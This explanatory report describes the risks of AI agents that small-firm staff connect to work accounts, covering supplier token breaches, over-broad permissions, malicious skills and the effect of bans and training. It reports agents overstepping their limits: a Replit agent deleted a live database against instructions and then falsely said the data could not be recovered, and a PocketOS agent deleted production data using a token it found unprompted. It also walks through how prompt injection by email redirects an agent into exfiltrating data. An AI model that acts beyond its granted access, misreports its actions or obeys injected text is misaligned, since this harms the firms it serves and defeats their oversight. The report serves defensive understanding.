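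Attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From there they moved into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and collected customers' tokens, according to Guardz's *The Salesloft Drift Breach and the Impact on Google Workspace*.

The attackers began using the tokens against customers by 8 August. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, tracked the thefts for Google until at least 18 August. The attackers first counted the records in each customer's Salesforce account, then exported large volumes of them, including support cases and users' contact details. They then searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys, which Larsen and colleagues think were the main target.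 Cancelling Drift's tokens would not have cancelled these credentials. An attacker could search the letting agency's twelve years of email in the same way and find the few passwords it contains.

The attackers deleted the jobs they had run, but the logs remained, so customers could still check them for signs of the theft. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potential victim organisations. Guardz writes as though the attackers took data from all 700, which is a stronger claim than Google made.

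On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft initially said, wrongly, that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift's email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then cancelled those tokens and switched off the connection, so the email access may have stayed open for about a week after the first cancellations. Within an affected company, only the mailboxes connected to Drift were at risk.

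Drift's language model played no part in this, so suppliers without an AI product can lose tokens in the same way. In June, Poireault (2026) reported in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* that at least five cyber security firms had confirmed that a breach at Klue, a business intelligence platform, affected them through its connection to Salesforce. If security companies can't always avoid a supplier like this, the owner of a small organisation probably can't either.

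### One employee who clicked "Allow All"

A 2026 case is closer to what might happen at the letting agency, because it started with one employee signing up for an AI product. Context.ai, a small AI company, offered consumers an office suite in which agents could write documents and act in the user's other applications. An employee of the web hosting company Vercel signed up with a work account and granted the "Allow All" permission. Vercel itself was not a customer, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

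In March an intruder got into Context.ai's systems and probably took tokens belonging to some of its consumer users. One of those tokens gave access to the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. According to Vercel (2026), the intruder moved from there to the employee's Vercel account, and then into internal systems that held settings for customers' websites, including some passwords and keys. Vercel told the affected customers to replace them and did not close the incident until October.

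According to Trend Micro, one Vercel customer reported that OpenAI warned them about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's public announcement. The customer's statement is the only evidence for this warning.

Each company stressed the other's part in the incident, and both were right. Context.ai noted that Vercel's settings had let an employee grant such broad access, and Vercel traced the incident to the break-in at Context.ai.

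A delayed warning matters more to a small firm. Context.ai discovered the intrusion in March and informed one customer it had identified. It learned only in April, after Vercel supplied information, that consumer users' tokens had probably been taken too. Because the employee had signed up alone, Context.ai had no business relationship with Vercel that would have prompted a warning. The letting agency would be in the same position, but it would not have investigators like Vercel's.

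Vercel believes the theft may have affected hundreds of Context.ai's users across many organisations, but neither company has said how many of those organisations are small. The clearest recent example of a supplier breach reaching small organisations is the one at Beacon, which supplies donor databases to more than 1,000 charities and other organisations, though it did not involve an AI integration. According to the August *Cyber roundup* (2026) from ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, an intruder broke in using compromised credentials and probably downloaded a copy of the whole database. Beacon told its customers to assume that all their data had been taken. Beacon had two recognised security certifications, ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus. The Cyber Readiness Institute advises small firms to look for a different one, SOC 2 Type II, when they choose an agent provider. Checking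 for it is a sensible way to rule out careless suppliers, but it doesn't remove the risk of a breach.

### Whose data is in a personal account?

The letting agency has no administrator's page for an employee's personal subscription, so it cannot set how long the chat history is kept or close the account. The agency's own mail service may list the agent among the connected programs, but it won't show what the property manager asked for or which documents went into the chat.

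The best-known worry is that AI companies will train models on the organisation's data. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could train on conversations from their consumer plans if the user's settings allowed it, while their business plans excluded customers' data by default. Anthropic extended its retention period to five years for consumers who agreed to training. A paid plan can still be a consumer plan, and a $20 subscription on a personal card normally comes with consumer terms. Both companies can change those terms, and agents now handle whole mailboxes as well as chats, so an owner needs to read the current terms for the plan that staff use.

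The Cyber Readiness Institute warns that customer lists used to train AI models could be exposed to a competitor. For a letting agency, the chat history is probably a bigger problem, because anyone who gets into the property manager's account could open an uploaded copy of a tenant's passport, while a model may never reproduce the passport number.

When an employee leaves, the agent's history in their personal account also goes with them. The property manager keeps the tenants' documents, the drafts to landlords and the instructions that made the agent useful. The agency loses its only record of why the agent booked one contractor and not another, unless the property manager agrees to hand it over. With a business account, the organisation can usually decide what happens to a leaver's work, though the details depend on the product.

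### The property manager resigns

Suppose the property manager connects a personal agent to the repairs mailbox in the spring, using one connector for mail and another for the calendar. They also paste the tenancy software's password into the chat, and sometimes check the mailbox from a laptop at home. In October they resign on good terms. The office manager collects the work laptop, deletes the property manager's own email account and thinks the job is done.

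Deleting a leaver's account is normally good advice, but it would not revoke the agent's tokens, because they belong to the repairs mailbox, which the organisation is keeping. Google's checklist for administrators includes changing the password, then separately reviewing the connected programs and revoking their access. A copy published by Suitebriar, which helps firms with Google's products, adds resetting the sign-in cookies, revoking app passwords and finally deleting the account. All of these steps apply to the leaver's own account.

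Some office suites let staff open a shared mailbox through their own accounts, in which case removing the leaver does close that route. Many small offices just have an ordinary account whose password everyone knows. If the letting agency is one of them, this is what remains open, and what happens when the office manager finally signs in to the mailbox and changes its password:

| What stays open | After the mailbox password changes |
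|---|---|
| The agent's access to the mail | Google cancels it; with Microsoft it can continue |
| The agent's access to the calendar | It may continue with either |
| The laptop at home, still signed in to the mailbox | With Microsoft, a login made with the old password ends; Google's checklist has a separate step for sign-in cookies |
| The tenancy software, whose password is in the chat | Still open |
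| Any other account with the same password | Still open |
| Tenants' emails and documents in the agent's history | Still there |

Access to the mailbox can also give access to other accounts. Many websites let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, so whoever can read the repairs mail could reset the password for services registered to that address, such as a contractor's booking site.

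Collecting or wiping a device doesn't cut off access to the account. Google notes that after an administrator wipes a phone, the user can still reach their data through the web and other authorised devices. Removing connected programs is also tedious. Nudge Security, which sells a tool for the job, says users have ten on average and that each takes several clicks to remove. A firm with ten staff could still do this in an afternoon, but somebody also has to remember to check the shared accounts.

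The property manager probably has no wish to read the agency's mail and may have forgotten about the agent. But if the agent starts whenever a repair request arrives and its access still works, it can go on answering tenants in the agency's name. In November, the tenant in Flat 3 might get a message promising an engineer on Thursday, and nobody in the office would know where it came from.

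## What goes wrong when an agent can reach more than its task needs?

If the letting agency's repairs agent runs in the property manager's mailbox, it can read everything else there, and perhaps the shared files and the accounts. This extra access can cause harm even if nobody steals a token or leaves the firm. The agent may misuse it by mistake, or because somebody outside the firm has found a way to influence the agent.

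### How access outgrows the task

Permission scopes are defined by type of data and action, not by office task. The repairs job involves a few dozen emails, some of the tenancy records and a small part of the accounts, but no mail service offers a "repairs" permission. The employee has to pick a permission that covers the job, and it usually covers much more.

People can also miss a narrower option when there is one. Railway, which hosts other firms' software and data, offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or a single project. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious, and the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Railway built its service for software engineers, and an office manager facing a similar choice is unlikely to do better.

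Consent pages make this worse because a product tends to request, on the first day, all the access its features might need. The employee sees the request halfway through a job and can often only accept it or give up. The Vercel employee who clicked "Allow All" was in that position. As the Cyber Readiness Institute points out, small firms can now also build their own agents in a few clicks, so the same person may design an agent and approve its access within five minutes.

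Access also tends to stay once someone has granted it. Suppose the owner of the letting agency gives the agent access to the accounts folder in March to help chase late rent. The job takes a week, but the agent can still open the folder in November. Someone would fix missing access the same day because the agent would fail without it, but excess access produces no error message, so nobody has a reason to review it.

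ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe a technical version of the same problem, in which some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts up and rely on that result for every later action. An attacker who takes over part of the system afterwards can use the old approval.

Finally, an agent can open files the firm has already shared too widely. Small firms often have a folder that somebody opened to all staff as a quick fix, and payroll records or a disciplinary letter may have ended up in it. Such files had some protection while nobody knew they were there, but an agent that searches everything the account can open may find them while looking for the holiday rota.

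In February 2026, a bug caused Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise confidential emails despite their sensitivity labels, according to ICAEW's *Cyber* (2026). Microsoft fixed the bug and said it had not given anyone information they weren't already authorised to see. That is much less reassuring for a firm of ten where everyone is authorised to see nearly everything than for a company that sets its permissions carefully.

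### Mistakes without an attacker

In the best-known early case, in July 2025, an AI agent deleted an application's live database after being told to make no further changes without permission. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software company leaders, was building the application with an agent from Replit, a service that writes software from plain-language requests. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but Replit's rollback feature restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

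A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates it to 24 April. PocketOS was using Cursor, a program for writing software, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the public account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane.

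The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a practice copy of the system where mistakes shouldn't affect customers. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It made the deletion with a Railway token it found in a file on the user's computer. Crane said the company had created the token only to add and remove web addresses.

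The token covered the entire account. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and the deletion took about nine seconds. PocketOS lost three months of reservations, along with new customer sign-ups and other data that rental firms needed to operate. The backups also seemed to be gone. Crane described a 30-hour disruption.

PocketOS recovered all its data. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another location, and its chief executive said staff restored the data within 30 minutes of making contact with Crane. Abdelwahab explains that the ordinary backups had only looked unavailable because the deletion had hidden them. A person who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

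Crane blamed Railway for carrying out a destructive request without asking for confirmation, while Railway's chief executive described a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything. Both faults contributed, but the token seems the more useful lesson for other firms. If it had covered only the staging environment, the same mistake would have destroyed a practice copy. PocketOS hadn't deliberately given the agent this token, so a list of the agent's official permissions would not have shown the risk. At the letting agency, an agent could similarly gain unintended access by finding a password in an old email or a spreadsheet.

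When Crane asked the agent what had happened, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, adding "I didn't verify". This reply, which news reports emphasised, is weak evidence of the cause because a language model can write a fluent explanation whether or not the explanation is true. The recorded command and the token's scope are much better evidence.

Newer models may be less likely to reach beyond the access they were given. Pogorelec (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 breaks out of sandboxes, or closed-off test environments, less than before (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

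PocketOS and Replit's customer were both making software, but agents can also do damage in ordinary office work. Tom's Hardware reports that an agent given the seemingly harmless task of renumbering pages accidentally deleted a law professor's entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes (*Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). Another agent, which had access to a production server, reportedly deleted months of work on a TV show's edit weeks before release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

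Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software for securing AI and data, so it benefits from a long list. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how many agents ran without incident over the same period, or how many accidents went unreported. Owners therefore can't use the count to estimate how likely an accident is, though it does suggest that what happened at PocketOS wasn't a one-off.

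### How a tenant's email could redirect the agent

An agent can make a bad choice on its own, or an outsider can lead it into one through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in text the agent reads. Anyone can send such text to the letting agency because it publishes its contact address.

An attacker would email the repairs mailbox about a plausible problem, such as a leaking tap, and include text meant for the agent. They could hide that text from human readers, for instance by matching its colour to the background or putting it in an attachment, or simply place it at the bottom of a long email.

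When the agent next collects the unread mail, its software passes the whole message to the language model. The model should treat all of it as information about a repair. If the attack works, the model treats part of it as an instruction and requests other actions, such as searching the mailbox for bank details and sending the results to an outside address. The software carries out these requests because the agent's token allows them. If the agent also books the plumber, the office sees a completed repair and no sign of trouble.

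The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the agency's computers, and staff don't have to click on anything. The message might come from a real tenant's address if someone has broken into the tenant's account. The attack could also come through hidden text that the agent reads on a contractor's website.

An attack can have effects beyond the first message. The Cyber Readiness Institute warns that an attacker can plant false information in an agent's memory. A false note that the heating engineer has a new bank account could have no effect until the next invoice arrives weeks later. The institute also mentions a cruder attack, in which someone tricks an agent into running thousands of tasks and leaves the firm with the bill.

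The same hostile email would have very different results depending on the agent's access:

| What the repairs agent can do | What a successful attacker could get it to do |
|---|---|
| Read repair messages and prepare drafts for staff | Put a misleading draft in front of an employee |
| Read the whole mailbox and send mail | Send out tenants' documents and old passwords; write to landlords from the agency's address |
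| Edit contractor records and prepare payments | Give the owner a payment to release that has the wrong account number |
| Use the employee's signed-in browser | Act on any site where the employee is signed in |

An agent that lacks permission to send email may still leak information. If it can open web pages, an attacker can try to make it include the information in the address of a page that the attacker controls. Blocking outgoing mail but allowing browsing therefore leaves a way for information to leak. WeLiveSecurity's *The SMB cybersecurity squeeze*, published by ESET, makes the general point that once an agent can read internal documents and communicate externally, anything that influences its instructions can influence how it uses that access.

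### How often prompt injection works

AI companies and outside testers plant hostile instructions in test material and count how often an agent follows them. That rate has fallen quickly in 2026.

In February, Anthropic published figures on attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 working as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without the company's additional safeguards. When attackers could try 200 times, they succeeded in 78.6% of the test scenarios without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

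By July, the figures were far lower. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. They succeeded 2.6% of the time against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2.8% against its Fable 5. Anthropic said resistance to prompt injection was among the largest safety gains of Opus 5, in coding and computer use as well as browsing.

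Opus 5.5, the newest model, followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test the company published, but warns that in some circumstances it is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions.

These results are very good, and they justify less alarm than the demonstrations of 2025 did. But they cover only one company's models, and employees who pick an agent often don't know which model it uses. A home-made script may still run on an older or cheaper model, for which the February figures are a better guide. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

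A result of zero is also uncertain. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Testers chose the scenarios rather than sampling them at random, and real attackers will look for methods the testers missed.

Suppose the letting agency's repairs mailbox receives 60 emails per working day, or about 15,000 a year. An attack success rate of 2% applies only to emails that contain a hostile instruction. Nearly all of the 15,000 are harmless, so far fewer than 300 attacks would succeed, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many emails are hostile.

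The 2.0% success rate in Gray Swan's test was for 15 attempts. An optimistic assumption is that each attempt had the same independent chance of success, which would make the rate for one attempt about 0.13%, or 1 in 740. A more cautious assumption is that a skilled attacker does as well with one carefully prepared email as the testers did with 15, which gives 2% per email. The chance that at least one attack succeeds during the year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per email and n is the number of hostile emails.

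| Hostile emails in a year | Chance of at least one success at 0.13% each | At 2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (one a month) | 2% | 22% |
| 52 (one a week) | 7% | 65% |
| 250 (one every working day) | 29% | 99% |

The risk ranges from one that an owner could reasonably accept to near certainty. Most small firms today are probably near the top of the table, if they receive any such emails at all. But it costs very little to send the same text to thousands of firms. The ASD's ACSC guidance already describes attackers who put hostile instructions in ordinary phishing emails, so that an agent monitoring the mailbox downloads malware.

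The formula assumes that each email's chance of success is independent of the others, which isn't quite right. Wording that works on an agent once will probably work on it again, and at every other firm that uses the same product. A firm might therefore see no successful attacks for years and then several in a week, until the supplier blocks that method. The yearly average would hide this pattern, and a first year without a successful attack would be poor evidence that the agent is safe.

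In these tests, an attack succeeds if the agent follows the attacker's instruction. The results don't measure how much the firm would lose, which depends on what the agent can access. Even the worst figure in the table might be tolerable for an agent that only drafts replies to repair requests, but probably not for one that can access the whole mailbox and the accounts.

### Add-ons that bring their own instructions

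Hostile instructions can also arrive in something an employee installs on purpose. Many agents accept add-ons called skills, which are packages of instructions on how to do a job and which tools to use. A property manager might add one for reading contractors' invoices. A skill can be little more than a page of text, but the agent will follow it with whatever access it already has.

ESET scanned almost 900,000 different skills from popular collections between March and May 2026, according to WeLiveSecurity. It found more than 25,000 suspicious skills (about 1 in 36) and more than 3,000 clearly malicious ones (about 1 in 300). The malicious ones could steal passwords, copy out data or let an attacker run programs on the computer. ESET sells protection against such threats. It doesn't know how many people installed the skills, which matters because a few popular malicious skills could do more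 harm than thousands that nobody downloads.

Checking a skill before installing it gives only limited protection, because its author can later change the instructions or an online service the skill relies on. A skill that was safe when installed may later steal passwords. A tool's name and description can also mislead both employees and agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that attackers publish tools under names resembling those of legitimate ones, and that agents are more likely to select a tool with a persuasive description.

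The clearest example is OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It became very popular in late January 2026. In a passage reprinted by the Cyber Readiness Institute, the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that OpenClaw can only do an assistant's job properly if it can reach everything the user has. The newspaper thought it could work well for technical experts who know how to lock down their systems, but few ten-person offices have such an expert.

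OpenClaw users share skills through a public library called ClawHub. In early February, the security company Koi examined 2,857 of them and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, most of them from a single campaign. The skills looked useful and had professional documentation, but they told the user to first install another program, which was an infostealer. The attackers could succeed by persuading the user, without having to defeat the language model. OpenClaw responded by scanning ClawHub's skills with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. Such scans are good at detecting known malware but can miss a harmful instruction in plain English.

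Koi's 12% is about 36 times the share that ESET found malicious a few months later. Koi looked at one young library in the middle of an attack, while ESET covered many collections and may have used a stricter definition, so the difference doesn't show that skills became safer. Both figures give staff reason not to assume that an add-on in a public library has been vetted.

Another service popular with OpenClaw users was Moltbook, a social network where AI agents, rather than people, posted messages to each other. Its owner had used AI to generate the site and said he "didn't write one line of code". In February the security firm Wiz found that a badly configured database had exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, as ICAEW reported. Outsiders could also change the data, so an attacker could have altered posts that other people's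 agents would read, which is another route for prompt injection.

No letting agency has a business reason to send its agent to Moltbook, but an employee who tries it at home with an agent that is also connected to the work mailbox exposes the agency to whatever the agent reads there.

### When a trusted agent works for the wrong person

Prompt injection and hostile add-ons both exploit a weakness called the "confused deputy", in which a trusted program uses its own access on behalf of somebody who lacks that access. The name comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a program that had permission to write to protected files, including the company's billing records. A user who lacked that permission asked the program to save some output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the records. The program had no way to check whether it was using its permission for its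 owner or for the user.

ASD's ACSC and its partners give a hypothetical example of how this could happen with an AI agent. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on its decisions. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and that nobody considered risky. Through that tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have approved directly. The payments trigger no alarm because they come from a trusted agent.

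The letting agency could have the same problem with fewer parts. Its minor tool might be an add-on that finds free appointments in contractors' diaries. If the add-on can pass instructions to an agent that prepares payments, its risk depends on what that agent can do. Someone who assessed the add-on alone would see little to worry about, since appointment times are hardly secret.

An employee may also misuse an agent. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an organisation's agent installs security updates and can change files anywhere on its computers. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, deleting records that might have revealed an intruder.

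A small firm can easily recreate this by sharing one agent among all its staff. Suppose the owner of the letting agency connects an agent with the owner's own account, which can open everything, and lets the whole office ask it questions. The newest recruit can't open the payroll folder but can ask the agent what a colleague earns, and the agent may look it up. The recruit may mean no harm. The folder's permissions are still correct, but they don't stop staff from getting its contents through the agent.

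The risk grows when agents pass work to each other. The agencies describe a support system in which a compromised scheduling tool gives an attacker access to customers' accounts, then to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In another scenario, agents keep handing each other unclear tasks until the system is overloaded, and later agents accept earlier agents' errors as fact. In a third, several agents' decisions lead to a wrong payment, and the records are so scattered that nobody can tell which decision caused it.

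Most ten-person firms don't have that many agents, but a simpler version of the problem can occur with two. If the repairs agent reads a false invoice in an email and enters it in the accounts, a separate bookkeeping agent sees an entry from a colleague's login, with no trace of the email. The owner is then asked to release the payment, and may well check it less carefully because two agents have already handled it.

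## Do bans, rules and training bring unapproved use under control?

The owner of the letting agency could try to avoid these failures by banning AI agents, allowing them only for low-risk work, or choosing one agent for the whole office and asking staff to declare any others. Each approach relies on staff following a rule that nobody in the office has the tools to enforce. Most of the evidence on whether people follow such rules concerns chatbots or phishing emails and comes mainly from much larger organisations.

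### Three approaches

A ban is easy to remember and costs nothing to introduce, and the owner doesn't have to judge products that change every few months. If everyone obeys, no one can steal an agent's access token or redirect an agent with a hostile email. An opinion piece in cloudmagazin (2026) argues that permanent bans fail because people keep using AI out of sight, but it accepts a temporary ban as an emergency measure if the organisation has a clear plan for approving tools. An example would be a month's pause while the owner finds out what staff have connected.

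The six cyber agencies, including ASD's ACSC, took the middle position in May 2026, when they advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They warn that security tools and standards for agents are still immature and that agents can behave in ways their designers did not expect, so it makes sense to start where a mistake would do little harm. The agencies also suggest considering whether to drop repetitive tasks of little value or handle repetitive work in other ways. For example, the letting agency could put a repairs form on its website that sends boiler faults straight to the heating engineer, which would do part of the agent's job without a language model reading anyone's mail.

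The argument for approving an agent is that staff still want to save time after a ban, because their workload hasn't changed. If the firm pays for an agent, staff have less reason to find their own, and the owner controls the account. Canale and Soulis add that blocking tools pushes people towards personal devices, where the organisation can no longer see even part of what they do. They think the most effective control for well-meaning staff is often telling them that a policy exists, which tools it allows and whom to ask, but they did not test this. Approval could increase the risk, though, because colleagues who would never have tried an agent may start once the owner has endorsed one.

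### Is any office work low-risk?

The agencies' advice is easiest to follow where an organisation keeps sensitive information in separate systems. The letting agency keeps tenants' personal documents in its ordinary mailbox, so almost any job involving email is sensitive.

Some jobs clearly pass the test. An agent could compare contractors' published prices, or check what similar flats rent for, using public websites and none of the firm's accounts. Booking viewings is riskier, since the calendar may show tenants' names, their addresses and the hours when a home will be empty. Repairs, rent arrears and letters to landlords all fail because the agent would need access to the mailbox or the financial records. The advice therefore allows some research but rules out most of the administration that staff want help with.

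An owner might accept that result, since a firm that holds twelve years of other people's documents and has no security specialist is poorly placed to take risks. But staff may see little difference between this rule and a ban, and may ignore it for the same reasons they might ignore a ban.

Staff can also misread the rule in good faith. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) collected AI policies from clients who hire freelancers and asked 100 freelancers to rate what each policy allowed. Misunderstandings were greatest when a policy allowed AI for "minor" or "major" tasks. Freelancers considered drafting an email minor, but clients considered it major if the email went to a customer. Both groups agreed that proofreading was minor.

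People can disagree in the same way about what counts as "low-risk". The property manager may think of a repair request as routine, while the owner thinks of everything else in the mailbox. A small office may clear up such misunderstandings sooner than freelancers and their clients do, because employees work closer to the owner. Still, a rule that names the accounts agents may not touch would leave less to interpret than one based on risk, and the office manager could check whether staff follow at least part of it.

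### What staff do after a ban

Canale and Soulis argue that prohibition alone does not work. They cite *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026), which found that bans leave risk close to its starting level. This finding comes from a model of staff who use personal chatbot accounts for work, not from observing employees. The model ranks organisations on five levels, from a ban alone to continuous monitoring.

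One of the main outputs of Bello and Hastings's model is the share of recommended safeguards that an organisation cannot enforce because the accounts belong to its employees. They calculate this share as 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × c), where c is the proportion of seven types of security software that the organisation uses. They assume that an organisation with only a ban uses none of them, so c is 0 and the share is 0.77. If an organisation uses all seven, c is 1 and the share is 0.08.

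The finding about bans follows from how the model is set up. The formula has no term for employees who obey, so a ban that everyone followed would score the same as one that everyone ignored. Bello and Hastings state that the model is not empirical. When they varied some of their assumptions, the gap still shrank at every level, but the formula guarantees that result. The model is a reasonable argument for combining rules with other controls, but an owner can't use it to estimate how many staff would obey a ban.

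In two surveys, some workers said they would keep using AI despite a ban. Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned* reports a study by the accounting firm EisnerAmper of 1,017 American desk workers who had used AI in the past year. If their organisation banned AI, 28.3% said they would keep using it and another 14.5% said they might. In TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security*, a vendor's survey, 37% of decision-makers and 19% of other staff said they would carry on even if the ban were backed by disciplinary action.

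These answers suggest that most people would comply with a ban, although they are often cited as evidence that bans fail. But a small firm still has unapproved use if even one person continues. Suppose five people at the letting agency use AI, and each has a 28.3% chance of continuing after a ban, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them continues is 1 − 0.717⁵, or about 81%. This is only a rough guide, because people may behave better or worse than they tell a survey, and colleagues influence each other. TrustedTech's result also suggests that the owner may be the person most likely to break the ban.

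*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Some of the eight whose companies banned AI admitted using it secretly, and three participants described using it on a personal laptop instead of a work device. They had stronger reasons than most, because they felt giving up AI would put them at a disadvantage at work. An owner considering a ban should therefore ask whether anyone relies on AI because of a disability.

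Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed leaders of 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations, only three of which had 100 employees or fewer. One organisation reported no unapproved use and credited early, comprehensive blocking, though its leaders could only report what they had noticed. It also had technical means to enforce its rule, which the letting agency lacks. Leaders at other organisations warned that blocking would lead staff to use AI on personal devices instead.

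Providing approved tools did not end unapproved use either. Many of the organisations had provided one, most often Microsoft Copilot, and leaders thought this reduced the risk. But staff continued to use other products, particularly where the approved one seemed less capable or harder to get. None of the leaders reported unapproved use of agents, but the interviews ended in April, months before Muse and Dots were launched, so that finding may be out of date.

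These studies suggest that bans and approved tools both reduce unapproved use but don't end it. They don't show which reduces it more, because none of them compares similar organisations that differ only in their rule. For a firm of ten, the main advantage of approving tools is that staff who still use unapproved ones have less reason to hide it. This matters because an owner without security software can find some agents without help, but will probably miss others unless staff mention them.

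Bello and Hastings describe a case that shows why the rule should not be the only protection. In 2026, an employee of an American community bank used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank considered the event serious enough to report to the financial regulator, then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. A block on the bank's network might not stop somebody using a phone, but tighter access reduces the data they can copy.

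### Do written policies make staff safer?

*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. Those whose organisations had policies on generative AI knew more about how ChatGPT stores and processes data, although knowledge was low overall. They also used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks. The type of policy made no clear difference to how people used it.

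The survey did not measure whether people with a policy kept confidential material out of the chat. Using ChatGPT for more tasks could even mean giving it more of the firm's information. Nirschl and colleagues collected their data around early 2024, when few organisations had business accounts and agents were not yet common. Everyone in the sample used ChatGPT, so the survey excluded anyone who had stopped because of a policy.

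Nirschl and colleagues conclude that policies improve knowledge, but a survey taken at one point in time can't establish that. An employer that writes a policy may also run training, employ an IT manager or recruit people who already understand the product. Knowledge could also lead to policies, if knowledgeable staff ask for them.

Section's *Shadow AI is probably happening in your company* shows the problem more clearly. In this vendor's survey, people who used AI without approval averaged the 44th percentile for AI knowledge, while users at companies that approved of AI averaged the 52nd. Section acknowledges that approval tends to come with a paid product and training. The gap therefore doesn't show what would happen if the letting agency's owner approved AI and changed nothing else.

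Correlations can also make a good policy look bad. If the letting agency wrote its first policy after an agent emailed the wrong landlord, a survey would count it as a firm with a policy and an incident. Staff with a clear rule may also report more unapproved use because they know what the firm has approved. To measure the effect of a policy, researchers would need to introduce it in some randomly chosen firms before others, then compare what staff in each group connected to their accounts.

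In the freelance study, freelancers most commonly revealed their use of AI only when a client asked. They tended to volunteer it more readily under policies that encouraged AI, but clients more often demanded disclosure when their policies discouraged or prohibited it. If employees behave similarly, an owner who bans agents and asks staff to declare them is less likely to get honest answers than one who encourages their use.

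### What training changes

The best evidence on security training comes from a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The centre had randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link in a fake email saw a training page, and each group received a different style of training. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error message.

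Employees in the training groups failed the email tests 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a relative reduction of about 9.5%. In a ten-person firm where each person received one such email a month, that would mean about two fewer clicks a year out of 120 emails. The content of the email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a fake password message, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

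The effect was small partly because few people engaged with the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who were given one but did not finish it. The training may have taught them something, but more careful people may also be more likely to finish it.

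Ho and colleagues also examined the centre's compulsory annual security course. Employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. This is good evidence against a benefit that fades over the year. It can't rule out a lasting benefit, because the comparison included no employees who had never taken the course.

Random assignment is important because training usually goes to people who have already made a mistake. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing tests on 19,341 university staff. Among people who had clicked on one test and seen the training page, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. The paper estimates that the click and the training together account for between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points of this gap of about 11 points. The rest reflects differences between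 the people. A manager who saw only the two click rates could easily conclude that the training had doubled the risk. A firm could easily make the same mistake with AI if it trained only the employees it had caught using an unapproved agent.

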